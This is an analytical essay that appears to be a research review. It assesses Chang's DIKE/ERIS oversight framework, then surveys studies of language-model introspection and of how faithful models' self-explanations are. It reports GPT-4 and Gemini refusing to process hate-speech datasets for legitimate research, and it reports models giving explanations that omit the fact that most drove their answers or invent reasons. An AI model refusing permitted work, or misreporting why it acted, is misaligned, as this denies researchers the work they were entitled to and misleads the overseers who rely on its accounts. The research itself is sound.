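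ERIS gives the better answer, though mostly because DIKE's was so bad. A rule against mentioning men who kiss would be a bad rule anywhere. The sensible correction is to delete it, which would be meta-level feedback. In the example, the debate corrects the judgment of one sentence but leaves the rule in place, so the next user who mentions such a kiss may need the same correction.

### Love letters in place of hate speech

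Chang planned to test DIKE on two collections of hate speech from Kaggle, a data-sharing website, but GPT-4 and Gemini consistently refused to process them. He used love letters instead, reasoning that what one learns about love also helps with hate.

The refusals are a problem for the proposal as well as the study. Step 2 of the five-step procedure needs a model that will write harmful articles, which a model with ordinary safety training may refuse to do. An overseer also can't classify hate speech if it refuses to read it.

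The love letters in the studies are also a poor substitute for hate speech. They range from despair to joyful affection, and no position on that scale is unethical. DIKE could sort them perfectly and still be unable to identify what is wrong with calling people vermin.

### The emotions GPT-4 expected and the emotions it found

Chang's first study is the one that compared GPT-4's general idea of each kind of love letter with its reading of its own rewrites. Before it saw any letters, GPT-4 gave these answers for the seven registers:

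| Level | Register | Emotions GPT-4 named |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | Despair | Despair, grief |
| −0.6 | Longing | Sadness, anxiety |
| −0.3 | Wistfulness | Melancholy, sadness, anxiety, fear |
| 0 | Neutral | Serenity, indifference |
| +0.3 | Hopeful | Anticipation, love, hope |
| +0.6 | Contentment | Contentment, pleasure |
| +1.0 | Joyful affection | Love, joy, elation |

GPT-4's answer is tidy and partly circular, since it matched despair with despair and contentment with contentment. In the rewrites, sadness, fear, joy and love often occurred together in both the joyful and the despairing letters, which Chang had not expected.

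He thinks GPT-4's first answer reflects a habit, learned in training, of associating positive behaviour with positive emotions and negative behaviour with negative ones. Real letters are more mixed. For example, in a letter from Zelda Sayre to F. Scott Fitzgerald, he finds love at +1.0, happiness at +0.6, anxiety at −0.3 and despair at −1.0. He connects this mixture to theories that a person contains several "selves", such as Marvin Minsky's view of the mind as a society of simple agents.

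There are more ordinary explanations. The phrases he quotes from Sayre's letter are apparently her own, so the mixture was there before GPT-4 changed anything. Counting the emotions in the original letters would show how much of the love in the rewrites came from them. The method may also have encouraged mixtures. For example, if the instruction is to name the top five emotions, GPT-4 has to find five even in a letter that contains little but grief.

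Since GPT-4 also did the second analysis, it may have been wrong about the emotions in its rewrites. A word count or a panel of readers might have given a different result.

Even so, the difference matters to anyone building rules from a model's reports. An administrator who relied on the general answer would take love and joy as signs that a letter was fine, and would miss some of the despairing letters. It seems safer to ask a model about particular texts while they are in its context, and then check its answer against them.

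### Fewer than three letters

The second study tested whether the profiles help with classification. Chang built them from 54 letters and twelve well-known love poems, and kept another 24 letters for the test. DIKE's accuracy was 11.3 percentage points higher than that of GPT-4 with a zero-shot prompt, which asks for an answer without giving any examples.

On 24 letters, 11.3 points comes to about 2.7 letters. It isn't a whole number, so Chang may have averaged several runs or given partial credit. Either way, a gap of this size could easily be luck. If a classifier gets 80% of letters right in the long run, then the standard error of its score on 24 letters is

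$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{24}}\approx 0.08$$

or 8 points. The comparison is probably somewhat more precise than this suggests because both methods read the same letters, and Chang gives an error bar of 5%. But the test could have been much larger, given that the poster puts the love-letter collection at 9,700 items.

The reference labels are also open to question. Chang averaged ratings from GPT-4, Gemini and a group of five university students. If the three sources counted equally, language models supplied two thirds of each label. GPT-4 was also one of the two systems tested against these labels, and it had built the other system's profiles. It's hard to tell which system this favours. Using only the students' ratings would have avoided the problem.

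Chang reports one more figure in DIKE's favour, the entropy of its classifications. Entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its answers over the available levels:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{7}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of letters that the classifier puts at level *i*. The entropy was 1.80 for GPT-4, which often chose one of the two extremes, 2.13 for DIKE and 2.56 for the human annotators. Chang regards the greater variety as an advantage for complex behaviour. But a classifier that assigned the seven levels uniformly at random would approach the maximum, about 2.81, and would be useless. DIKE's entropy is closer than GPT-4's to the human annotators', which is mildly encouraging, but the entropy adds little else to the accuracy figure.

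### Debate and correction without a measured result

*A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment* relies on Chang's earlier debate experiments to address the remaining question of whether an adversary such as ERIS can prevent excessive censorship. In those experiments, models with opposing stances departed from their default language. The results are relevant to whether debate can bring out new arguments, but they don't show how many of DIKE's false alarms ERIS would overturn or how often it would reverse DIKE's correct decisions.

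The poster reports that 5% of cases went to a human, but it doesn't give the number of cases or indicate that anyone checked the other 95%. A low escalation rate would be encouraging if DIKE and ERIS usually agreed on the right answer, but two copies of a model that share a mistake would also rarely escalate a case.

Chang ran no separate experiment on correcting text. He argues that the letter rewriting had already demonstrated this ability, and he prints two rewritten letters as examples. GPT-4 can change the mood of a letter, but correcting a harmful text is harder because the model has to remove the harm and keep the meaning. The immigration example suggests that it may not manage both. The first study also slightly weakens his argument, because GPT-4 often still detected joy in letters that it had rewritten as despairing.

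### Keeping the overseer outside the model

Chang keeps DIKE separate from the model and offers it as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of outputs train the model itself. He argues that RLHF passes on the raters' biases and that the model may learn to exploit the scoring instead of behaving well. He also argues that training can damage knowledge the model already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, because the same parameters store both what it knows and how it behaves. These reasons for separating DIKE from the model don't depend on how well it sorts love letters.

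An overseer that only edits text can't cause that kind of forgetting. Administrators can inspect its guardrails and adapt them for another country without retraining the underlying model. These advantages would remain even if Chang replaced the emotion profiles with something better.

The drawback is that the underlying model doesn't change. Anyone who runs it without DIKE gets the original behaviour, and so does a user whose case DIKE misses. The lay summary of *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment* is therefore hard to accept. In it, Chang compares the system to raising a polite child and promises that the AI will "develop good habits from the start". DIKE is closer to an editor, because it inspects a draft and changes it if necessary.

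The separation may also be incomplete. In the companion paper, administrators review what DIKE and ERIS recommend, and their feedback enters "the traditional RLHF pipeline". Chang doesn't specify which model that pipeline trains. If it trains the main model, that model again risks forgetting, and people's corrections end up in its parameters, where nobody can read them as rules.

Chang acknowledges that his pilot studies "cannot definitively prove" that his modules are superior. He also says that a small set of basic emotions may miss much of what happens in real situations, and that fairness across cultures would need extensive validation. The ICML paper's conclusion still lists broader real-world evaluation as future work. No other research group appears to have published a test of DIKE and ERIS. Such a test could start with the experiment Chang first planned, using hate speech written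 by people, labels from human readers and a model that will process it.

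## Where a model's account of its own writing can come from

Chang's rules begin with a model's account of how it wrote a text. The model could draw that account from general knowledge of what sad or hateful writing is like, from reading the finished text, from some access to the process that produced it, or from all three at once.

Suppose GPT-4 has just written a very sad version of a Keats ode. The poem contains no skies, and a line about roses ends in "tomb", which the model chose early to rhyme with "bloom". If the model relies on general knowledge to describe what it wrote, it might list darkened skies anyway, since sad poems often have them. If it rereads the poem, it would leave out the skies and mention the tomb, but could only guess why the tomb is there. If it has access to the process that produced the poem, it could report that it chose "tomb" early for the rhyme.

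| Source of the report | What it gets right | Comparison that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What such texts usually contain | Ask for the list before the text exists |
| Reading | What this text contains | Ask another model about the same text |
| Access to the process | What led to this text | Change the model's internal state, keep the text the same, and ask again |

If a model lists much the same features before and after writing, general knowledge is enough to explain the list. Another model's description of the same poem, which Chang's experiment did not include, shows how much of the account reading alone can explain. But if the account changes with the model's internal state while the text stays the same, the model can't be getting all of it from the text.

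### Stockings and elephants

People also give confident accounts of causes they had no access to. In "Telling more than we can know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour with general ideas about what causes what. Outsiders share those ideas, and in several experiments they named much the same causes as the participants.

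Language models have learned from many such human accounts. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan propose a way to distinguish introspection from imitation. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model produced six lines in rhyming couplets, then described six steps, from brainstorming to revision. Its account included picturing the elephants on the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times, though the model couldn't have read anything aloud. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the account most likely imitates what human writers say about their work.

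They consider a more generous reading of the model's account, in which "thinking about" elephants might correspond to activations that represent elephants. The rhymes in the opening lines also did influence the later ones. But a process can loosely match the model's description without having caused it.

Gemini's story about reading aloud seems to imitate how poets talk. But Gemini also quoted its poem correctly and matched lines to suitable devices, for example the trumpeting elephants to sound. It couldn't have done that from general knowledge of how poets talk, so it was presumably also reading the poem.

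The source of GPT-4's table for Keats is harder to detect because the table contains no story and no claim as obviously false as having read a poem aloud.

Comșa and Shanahan accept one case as introspection, in which a model estimates its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. When they asked Gemini 1.0 Pro for its temperature directly, it usually denied having one, and sometimes took the question to be about body heat. It did better when it first wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged the setting from that sentence. At a low temperature it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW", and at a high one it wrote of "love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan chose these examples and don't report a success rate.

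Their criterion is hard to apply to a feature report. An instruction to write a sad poem changes the model's activations, which lead to bleak words, and the model reads those words and reports that it was aiming for despair. As with temperature, the chain runs from state to text to report. If the temperature case meets the criterion, this one seems to as well, even though any reader of the poem could have said the same.

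Lindsey prefers a stricter definition, which he credits to Song and co-authors. It requires the model's method to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. By that standard, GPT-4's table is introspective only if GPT-4 describes its poems better than, say, Gemini would, given the same poems and about the same amount of computation.

### Asking before the text exists

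Asking in advance may not test only general knowledge, because a model might also be able to work out what it in particular would write. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for this ability in *Looking Inward*. They gave a model a prompt and asked about a property of the answer it would give, such as the answer's second character or whether it would choose the option that makes more money. Then they ran the prompt by itself and compared the actual answer with the prediction. The model had to answer without reasoning in writing first.

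Without special training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. After the researchers trained each model on examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The examples themselves might explain that improvement, since they show what the model tends to do. So the researchers also trained models on each other's behaviour:

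| Whose behaviour | Llama 70B's predictions | GPT-4o's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% correct | 31.8% correct |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% correct | 49.4% correct |

Each model did better on itself, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

In another test, Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour of the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself by training it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples asked the model about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had been relying on a memorised description of itself, its predictions probably wouldn't have shifted to match the new behaviour.

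They suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then works out a property of the result. This would explain why the ability failed on longer texts. Even after training, models couldn't beat the guessing baseline when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the main character's name in a story, or the length of a response. Predicting a review's sentiment is the closest task in the study to reporting linguistic features, but it is much simpler than listing imagery and sentence structure.

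The advantage also disappeared when the task was to predict whether the model would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", which matters for oversight. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

This study also included GPT-4, which produced Chang's table. Before training, only GPT-4o beat the guessing baseline, and only slightly. So if GPT-4 could have produced its Keats table before writing the poems, general knowledge would be a much more likely explanation than an ability to predict its own poems.

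### Asking a close relative

Binder's result has another possible explanation, because Llama and GPT-4o are very different models. A model may predict itself well without introspection because no other model resembles it as closely, just as someone's identical twin would probably predict their habits better than a stranger would.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for similarity between models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open models, including some that had the same design and differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training, which made them about as similar as two language models can be.

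The researchers measured what each model preferred in two ways. The direct measure uses the probabilities it assigns to a pair of sentences, *S*₁ and *S*₂, one of them grammatical and the other not:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)$$

A positive value means that the model is more likely to write *S*₁. For the other measure, they asked the model a question such as which sentence was better English, with "1" and "2" as the possible answers:

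$$\Delta_{\text{meta}}=\log P(\text{“1”})-\log P(\text{“2”})$$

They put the sentences in both orders and averaged, in case the model simply liked answering "1".

If a model has access to its own preferences, its answers should correlate more strongly with its own probabilities than with those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues tested this on 294 sentence pairs on which at least some of the models disagreed. A model's answers matched the nearly identical model's probabilities about as well as its own. The average correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. The models could do the task, since all of them picked the grammatical sentence more often than chance.

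In a second experiment, the researchers asked models which of two words would better continue a passage. They tested 1,000 items each of Wikipedia articles, recent news, grammatical nonsense and strings of random words, and again found no special self-knowledge.

This is close to what a feature report requires, because writing "dim" where Wordsworth wrote "mild" is a preference for one word over another. These models couldn't report such preferences any better than a near copy could. They also had no training in self-prediction, so they resembled Chang's GPT-4 more closely than Binder's trained models did.

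Song and colleagues' null result is inconclusive, and they allow that larger, closed models might do better. They also asked about sentences that other people had written or assembled, whereas a model that has just written a poem has activations from the writing to draw on.

### Changing the state and keeping the text

Lindsey tested whether models use those activations. He recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words. This gave him a vector that roughly represents bread, which he could add to the model's activations while it read something else, without changing the text.

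Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 that he might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. When he injected a vector representing a concept at the best layer and strength, the model detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The vectors did not make the model say yes to unrelated questions that it normally answers with no, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain the detections.

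In successful trials, the model reported the injection before it had written anything that could have given the concept away, so it wasn't relying on its own output. But the researcher could verify only that the model had detected an injection and named the right concept. When the model added that the thought felt "overly intense", it may have been making that up.

The model also recognised injections much more often when it was warned that there might be something to find. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its answers in 2 of 50 trials suggested that it had recognised the injection. Chang's question to GPT-4 contained no such warning, though it was clearly about GPT-4's own writing.

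Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a feature report, because it is about a word the model appears to have written. He showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and then put an unrelated word, such as "bread", in the model's reply himself. When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually apologised and called it an accident.

He then repeated the conversation with the bread vector added to the activations *before* the reply. The visible text was identical, but the model was less likely to apologise and sometimes insisted it had meant to say "bread". Adding the vector later, while the model read the question about its intentions, had no similar effect. The model seems to have checked the word against what it had been preparing to say.

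This is good evidence that a model's account of its own words can depend on something other than the words. But the model also gave a false explanation of why bread had come to mind, when the real reason was Lindsey's intervention. Its answer therefore contained both a judgement based on an earlier internal state and an invented reason, and a reader would have had no way to tell which was which.

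### How much it takes to notice an injection

Critics have asked whether detecting an injection requires much self-knowledge. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave the open model OLMo 3 nine short sentences to read and disturbed its activations on one of them. They asked the model which sentence this was. They also trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to identify the sentence from the model's activations just before it answered.

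They could compare the two throughout OLMo's training, because its developers published versions from many stages:

| Stage of OLMo 3 32B | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training text | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The location was easy to read from the activations long before the model could report it. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance among nine sentences.

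Rubin and colleagues argue that a model could learn to report such an obvious trace without being able to inspect the rest of its computation. Their disturbance was obvious, at four times the size of a typical activation. The released model's accuracy also depended on where they applied the disturbance, falling from 89.6% to 37.7% when they moved it from the first layer to a slightly later one. They acknowledge that the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the same information.

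They also cite work by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who found that models can detect an internal disturbance without reliably identifying its content. Lindsey's results also suggest this, since Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed even random vectors when they were strong enough. This ability would be of little use for a feature report, because a model that detects only that something unusual happened while it was writing can't report that it chose short sentences to convey disgust.

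### Which internal states a model can put into words

A model might have access to some causes of its writing and not others. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a Claude model's activations that it can put into words. They measured how a small change to the activations at one layer affects the final layer, at the same position or later in the text, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

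$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $t'$ is any position from $t$ onwards. The final layer determines which word comes next, so the average gives a direction for each word in the vocabulary. Activity in a word's direction makes the model more likely to produce that word, though not necessarily straight away. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens and use "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few of these directions can describe.

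To test whether reports depend on the J-space, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of the item into the parts inside and outside the J-space, then replaced one part at a time with the matching part for a different item. Replacing the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the other part did so in only 5%, even though it accounted for about 93% of the representation's variance.

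So most of what the model represents about a concept seems to have little direct effect on what it reports. Some properties of its writing also don't appear in the J-space until someone asks about them. In one example, the model read a passage that called for an adjective next. When asked for the next word, it gave an adjective, but the lens showed no word for "adjective" while the model read the passage. The label did appear when the task was to name the part of speech. The same happened with the past tense.

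Gurnee and colleagues went further with passages in Spanish. They swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space and gave the model different tasks:

- When they asked it to name the language of the passage, it answered French.
- When they asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo.
- When they asked it to continue the passage, it carried on in fluent Spanish.

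The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space in all three cases, but changing it affected only what the model said about the language. Something elsewhere in the model kept its writing in Spanish. The same pattern held across eight passages.

A feature report could go wrong in this way. If someone asks a model about its sentence structure, the question may bring the label "short sentences" into the J-space, and the model may report it accurately. But the label would come from reading the text to answer the question, and it might have played no part in the writing.

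Rhyme seems to be different. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the J-space, which is the part of the activations that supports reports, held "fight" before the model began the next line. That line became "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so the plan was affecting the writing.

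Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that Claude still wrote fluently and classified sentiment about as well as before when the researchers removed the most active contents of the J-space. But its rhyming poetry became worse than a much smaller model's.

A model is therefore more likely to report faithfully on its rhymes than on its grammar. These experiments don't show whether the *mood* of a poem works more like a rhyme or more like a verb tense.

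The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it might find "gloom" but would miss "a simile that undermines the romance". The researchers also found these directions by looking for effects on the model's words, so the link to speech is partly built in. The comparison between the J-space and the remainder is therefore more informative than the fact that J-space swaps change what the model says.

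The work has received some outside scrutiny. Dehaene and Naccache (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026) exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey before publication, and Anthropic's researchers revised their report partly in response. *J-Space*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes an attempt to reproduce a small example on an open model. Neither independently repeats the swap experiments.

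### The likeliest source of GPT-4's table

Most of the Keats table probably comes from general knowledge, guided by the instruction. Much of the table only restates the mood Chang asked for, and it is as tidy as GPT-4's answer about love letters it hadn't yet seen.

A few entries, such as the summer waters, may have come from reading the text, as much of Gemini's report on Juliet probably did. The models could have written both reports without any access to the writing process. Some access may have contributed, but nothing they wrote gives a reader reason to suspect it.

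Running the controls missing from the Keats experiment could change this assessment. Suppose GPT-4 reported a habit it hadn't listed in advance, such as ending stanzas on questions, and a count confirmed it. That would be evidence that its report came from reading the poems. If other models, even a near copy of GPT-4, missed the habit when given the same poems, it would become a serious possibility that GPT-4 had access to how it wrote them.

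The most convincing test would combine Lindsey's method with the Jacobian lens. Researchers could let a model write a couplet, find the planned rhyme in its activations, and later ask why the line turned out as it did. They would then show the model the same couplet, but with a different plan in the activations from before the line, and ask again. A model that relied only on reading the couplet should give the same account both times. If the account consistently changed to match the plan, at least that part of the report would come from access to the model's earlier activations.

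None of these studies ran that test on a feature report. Researchers could try it on an open model, but only OpenAI could run it on GPT-4, because nobody else has access to the model's activations.

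## How to test whether a reported feature matters

Most tests of faithfulness edit the input. If a model judges a film review positive and names "fantastic" as the decisive word, a researcher can delete "fantastic", ask again and see whether the judgment changes. This doesn't work for a feature report, because the reported features are in the model's output. GPT-4 was asked to make a Keats poem very sad, and the darkened skies it listed were in the poem it wrote. Deleting them afterwards can't change how GPT-4 wrote the poem, though it may change how the poem affects a reader.

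A researcher could partly get around this because GPT-4's own words become part of its input as it writes. They could take the first stanza of the sad version, replace its dark sky with a clear one, and ask GPT-4 to continue from there. If the new stanzas were usually less bleak than the original ones, the sky probably influenced the rest of the poem. That wouldn't explain why GPT-4 wrote about a dark sky in the first place.

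Other tests have to change something else, such as the finished text, the instruction, what an observer knows, or the model's activations (as in steering experiments).

### Four tests for a feature report

Suppose GPT-4 writes two new versions of a 200-word passage of Keats, one neutral in mood and one very sad, then reports that it used sorrowful vocabulary to make the second version sad. The numbers in this example are invented.

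The easiest test is to count how often the feature appears in each version. Sadness words make up 2% of the neutral version (4 words) and 7% of the sad one (14 words). If each of those 18 words were equally likely to appear in either version, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time, so the difference is probably real.

To find out whether the words affect readers, an editor replaces the ten extra sadness words with neutral ones. Readers then rate the sadness of each version from 1 to 7, without knowing which is which. They give the neutral version 2, the sad version 6 and the edited version 5. The share of the effect that disappears with the words is

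$$\frac{6-5}{6-2}=25\%$$

The editor should also replace ten other words in a further copy, since clumsy editing could lower the rating by itself.

Next, the researcher forbids the feature by asking GPT-4 for a very sad version with no sadness words. GPT-4 complies, and readers rate the result 5.8. It evidently has other ways to make a poem sad, perhaps through what happens in it. An administrator who banned sorrowful vocabulary from a company's letters therefore might not keep despair out of them. But the result doesn't show that the original report was wrong, because GPT-4 could have relied on sadness words when they were allowed.

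Banning a feature GPT-4 listed is more informative if the researcher compares it with banning one GPT-4 didn't list, such as questions. If the poems lose more of their sadness without the listed feature than without the unlisted one, that is some evidence that GPT-4 uses the listed feature to make them sad.

An observer can also try to predict GPT-4's next rewrite. *Simulatability* is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. Nobody could predict a poem word for word, so the observer gets a new passage of Keats and some yes-or-no questions about the sad version GPT-4 will write. Will sadness words make up more than 5% of it? Will it mention the sky? With only the earlier rewrite to go on, the observer answers 70% of the questions correctly, and with the report as well, 79%. The report has closed

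$$\frac{79-70}{100-70}=30\%$$

of the remaining error. Dividing by the remaining error allows for the fact that some behaviour is easy to predict anyway. An observer who starts at 91% can't gain more than nine points.

The count tests the claim that the feature is present, and the readers' ratings test the claim about its effect. The ban and the prediction provide only indirect evidence for or against the claim about cause.

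Chang ran none of these four tests on GPT-4's table for Keats or Gemini's list for Juliet. Most of the evidence on faithfulness comes from a different task, in which a model reads a text, chooses an answer and explains its choice. That evidence is only suggestive of how faithful feature reports would be.

### Deleting words from film reviews

An early study of this kind tested ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues gave it 100 sentences from film reviews and asked whether each was positive, how confident it was, and which words mattered most. They then measured what happened to its confidence, *f*, when they changed the sentence:

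$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x_{-k}) \qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x_k)$$

Here $x$ is the full sentence, $x_{-k}$ is the sentence without the *k* words ChatGPT named, and $x_k$ contains only those words. If the words mattered, removing them should lower confidence a lot, and removing everything else should lower it only a little.

Removing the words ChatGPT named lowered the score by 0.10 when it explained before it judged, and by 0.11 when it judged first. LIME, a conventional method, deletes many random sets of words and estimates how much each word contributes. Removing the words LIME picked lowered the score by 0.17 and 0.18 in the same two cases. On sufficiency, ChatGPT's words did very slightly better than LIME's. When ChatGPT scored every word instead of naming a few, it did about as well as LIME overall and took much less time than LIME's roughly 20 minutes per explanation.

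Matching LIME was not a high standard here, because ChatGPT's verdicts hardly depended on single words. Deleting a word made no difference for 82.6% of words when ChatGPT explained first, and for 54.5% when it judged first. A sentence that called a film one of the "greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" scored 0.90, and it still scored 0.80 when cut to "One of the , movies". Huang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT inferred the missing words, as a person might.

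A negative result is hard to interpret. If removing "greatest" doesn't change the verdict, the word may have had no influence, or it may have been one of several reasons that were each enough. For example, a poem with a dark sky, a funeral and the word "despair" may still be sad after an editor removes the dark sky.

The value of *f* is also a problem because the researchers had no access to ChatGPT's internal probabilities. They instead used a confidence figure that ChatGPT wrote in its answer, usually a round number such as 0.8, so the test compared one self-report with another. The word scores weren't much more trustworthy. When the researchers included an example that gave "great" a score of 0.825, ChatGPT gave the word exactly the same score in a new review.

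Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used what they call self-consistency checks instead of confidence figures. They asked a model to list the words needed to determine a review's sentiment, and replaced each with "REDACTED". Then they asked for the sentiment again, with "unknown" as a possible answer. The explanation passed if the model could no longer determine the sentiment.

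In another version, the model made a small edit that should reverse its own verdict, and the explanation passed if the verdict changed. The researchers always repeated the question in a new conversation, because in the old one the model could simply have matched its answer to its explanation.

In tests of five open models on four tasks, faithfulness depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. On film reviews, Llama 2 was most faithful when it edited the text, Mistral when it listed words, and Falcon 40B when it blacked out the words itself. The largest Llama 2 model's edits worked for film reviews but not for the other three tasks.

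As Madsen and colleagues point out, a model could pass these checks without self-knowledge by judging reviews as people do and choosing the edits people would choose. It made little difference whether they asked Llama 2 what it would answer or what a human would answer, which fits this explanation.

They see no reason to trust free-form explanations that can't be checked this way. A feature report is close to free-form, but the editing version of the check could suit it well. GPT-4 would make the smallest change that should make its very sad poem neutral, and readers would rate the edited poem.

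### Comparing the reasons a model gives with their effects

A pass-or-fail check of an explanation ignores differences in how much each reason mattered. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead compared how much each fact in a question affected a model's answer with how often the model's explanations gave that fact as a reason.

They used GPT-4o as an assistant. It listed the concepts in a question, such as a patient's symptoms or vital signs, and wrote new versions of the question in which one concept was missing or different. The model under test then answered every version 50 times. The causal effect of a concept *C* on question *x* is

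$$CE(x,C)=\frac{1}{|V'|}\sum_{c'\in V'}D_{KL}\big(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\;\|\;P(Y\mid x)\big)$$

In this formula, $V'$ is the set of alternative values for the concept, $x_{c\to c'}$ is the question with the value *c* changed to *c′*, and $Y$ is the model's answer. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the new spread of answers is from the old one. It is zero if nothing changes. If a model chose one of two treatments 80% of the time, and only 50% of the time once a symptom was gone, the divergence would be

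$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2}\approx 0.22$$

The other half of the comparison is the explanation-implied effect, *EE*. This is the proportion of explanations, averaged over the original question and its variants, that imply the concept influenced the answer. The faithfulness of a model's explanations for a question is the correlation between the two across all the concepts in it:

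$$F(x)=\text{Pearson correlation}\big(CE(x,\mathbf{C}),\,EE(x,\mathbf{C})\big)$$

A score near 1 means the model mentions a concept more often when that concept has a larger effect on its answers. A score near 0 means its mentions don't help predict the effects.

One question from a medical licensing exam concerns a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses hospital meals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to choose the best long-term treatment. The results for three facts were:

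| Fact | Effect on Claude's answers | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

Claude never mentioned the fact that affected its answers most, so a doctor reading its explanations would have looked at the wrong evidence. The score for this question was −0.27, but the 90% interval (−0.75 to 0.22) includes zero.

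Over 30 medical questions, the average faithfulness score was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 30 questions about social stereotypes, the scores were higher, at 0.75, 0.56 and 0.62, though there too some explanations hid a bias. The samples are small, and Claude's interval for medicine runs from 0.01 to 0.59, so its medical explanations could have been nearly useless or fairly good, and GPT-3.5 may not have been the most faithful of the three.

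To compute the score, Matton and colleagues rescale the effects within each question before comparing them, so small differences can count as much as large ones. On the question about the cheerleader, GPT-4o's largest effects were only about 0.04, so its low score of 0.13 is weak evidence that it left out something important.

### Predicting the answer to a similar question

The strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, February 2026), which starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. For example, a model might say that a patient has heart disease but change its answer for a patient who differs only in age. An explanation that mentioned age would have helped an observer predict the change.

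Researchers turned seven datasets into questions with two possible answers. Most questions were about people, such as whether a patient had diabetes or whether an employee would soon leave, and one set was about whom a self-driving car should spare. The researchers paired each question with a similar one. Except in the self-driving car set, the paired questions came from real records in the same dataset and differed in at most two details.

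Using existing records avoids impossible cases. Matton's method, by contrast, produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through the menopause at 40 or later when it was applied to breast cancer data. Changing two details at once can also show how facts work together.

The test itself has three steps:

1. A model answers the first question and explains its answer.
2. An observer, which is another language model, sees the question and the answer and predicts what the first model will say to the paired question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
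3. The first model answers the paired question, which shows whether the observer was right.

Mayne and colleagues did this for 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions and averaged the results over five observers. Their main measure is normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

$$NSG=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

The calculation in the Keats example also works on real results. For Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B, the observers' accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%, which cut their error rate by 36.5%. This was the largest reduction, and the smallest was 11.0%, for Qwen 3 0.6B.

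| Family | NSG in per cent, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 11.0, 15.8, 24.2, 29.2, 33.9, 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 17.5, 36.5, 33.7, 34.9 |
| GPT-5 | 32.8, 34.3, 34.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 26.8, 33.8, 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 30.8, 28.4 |

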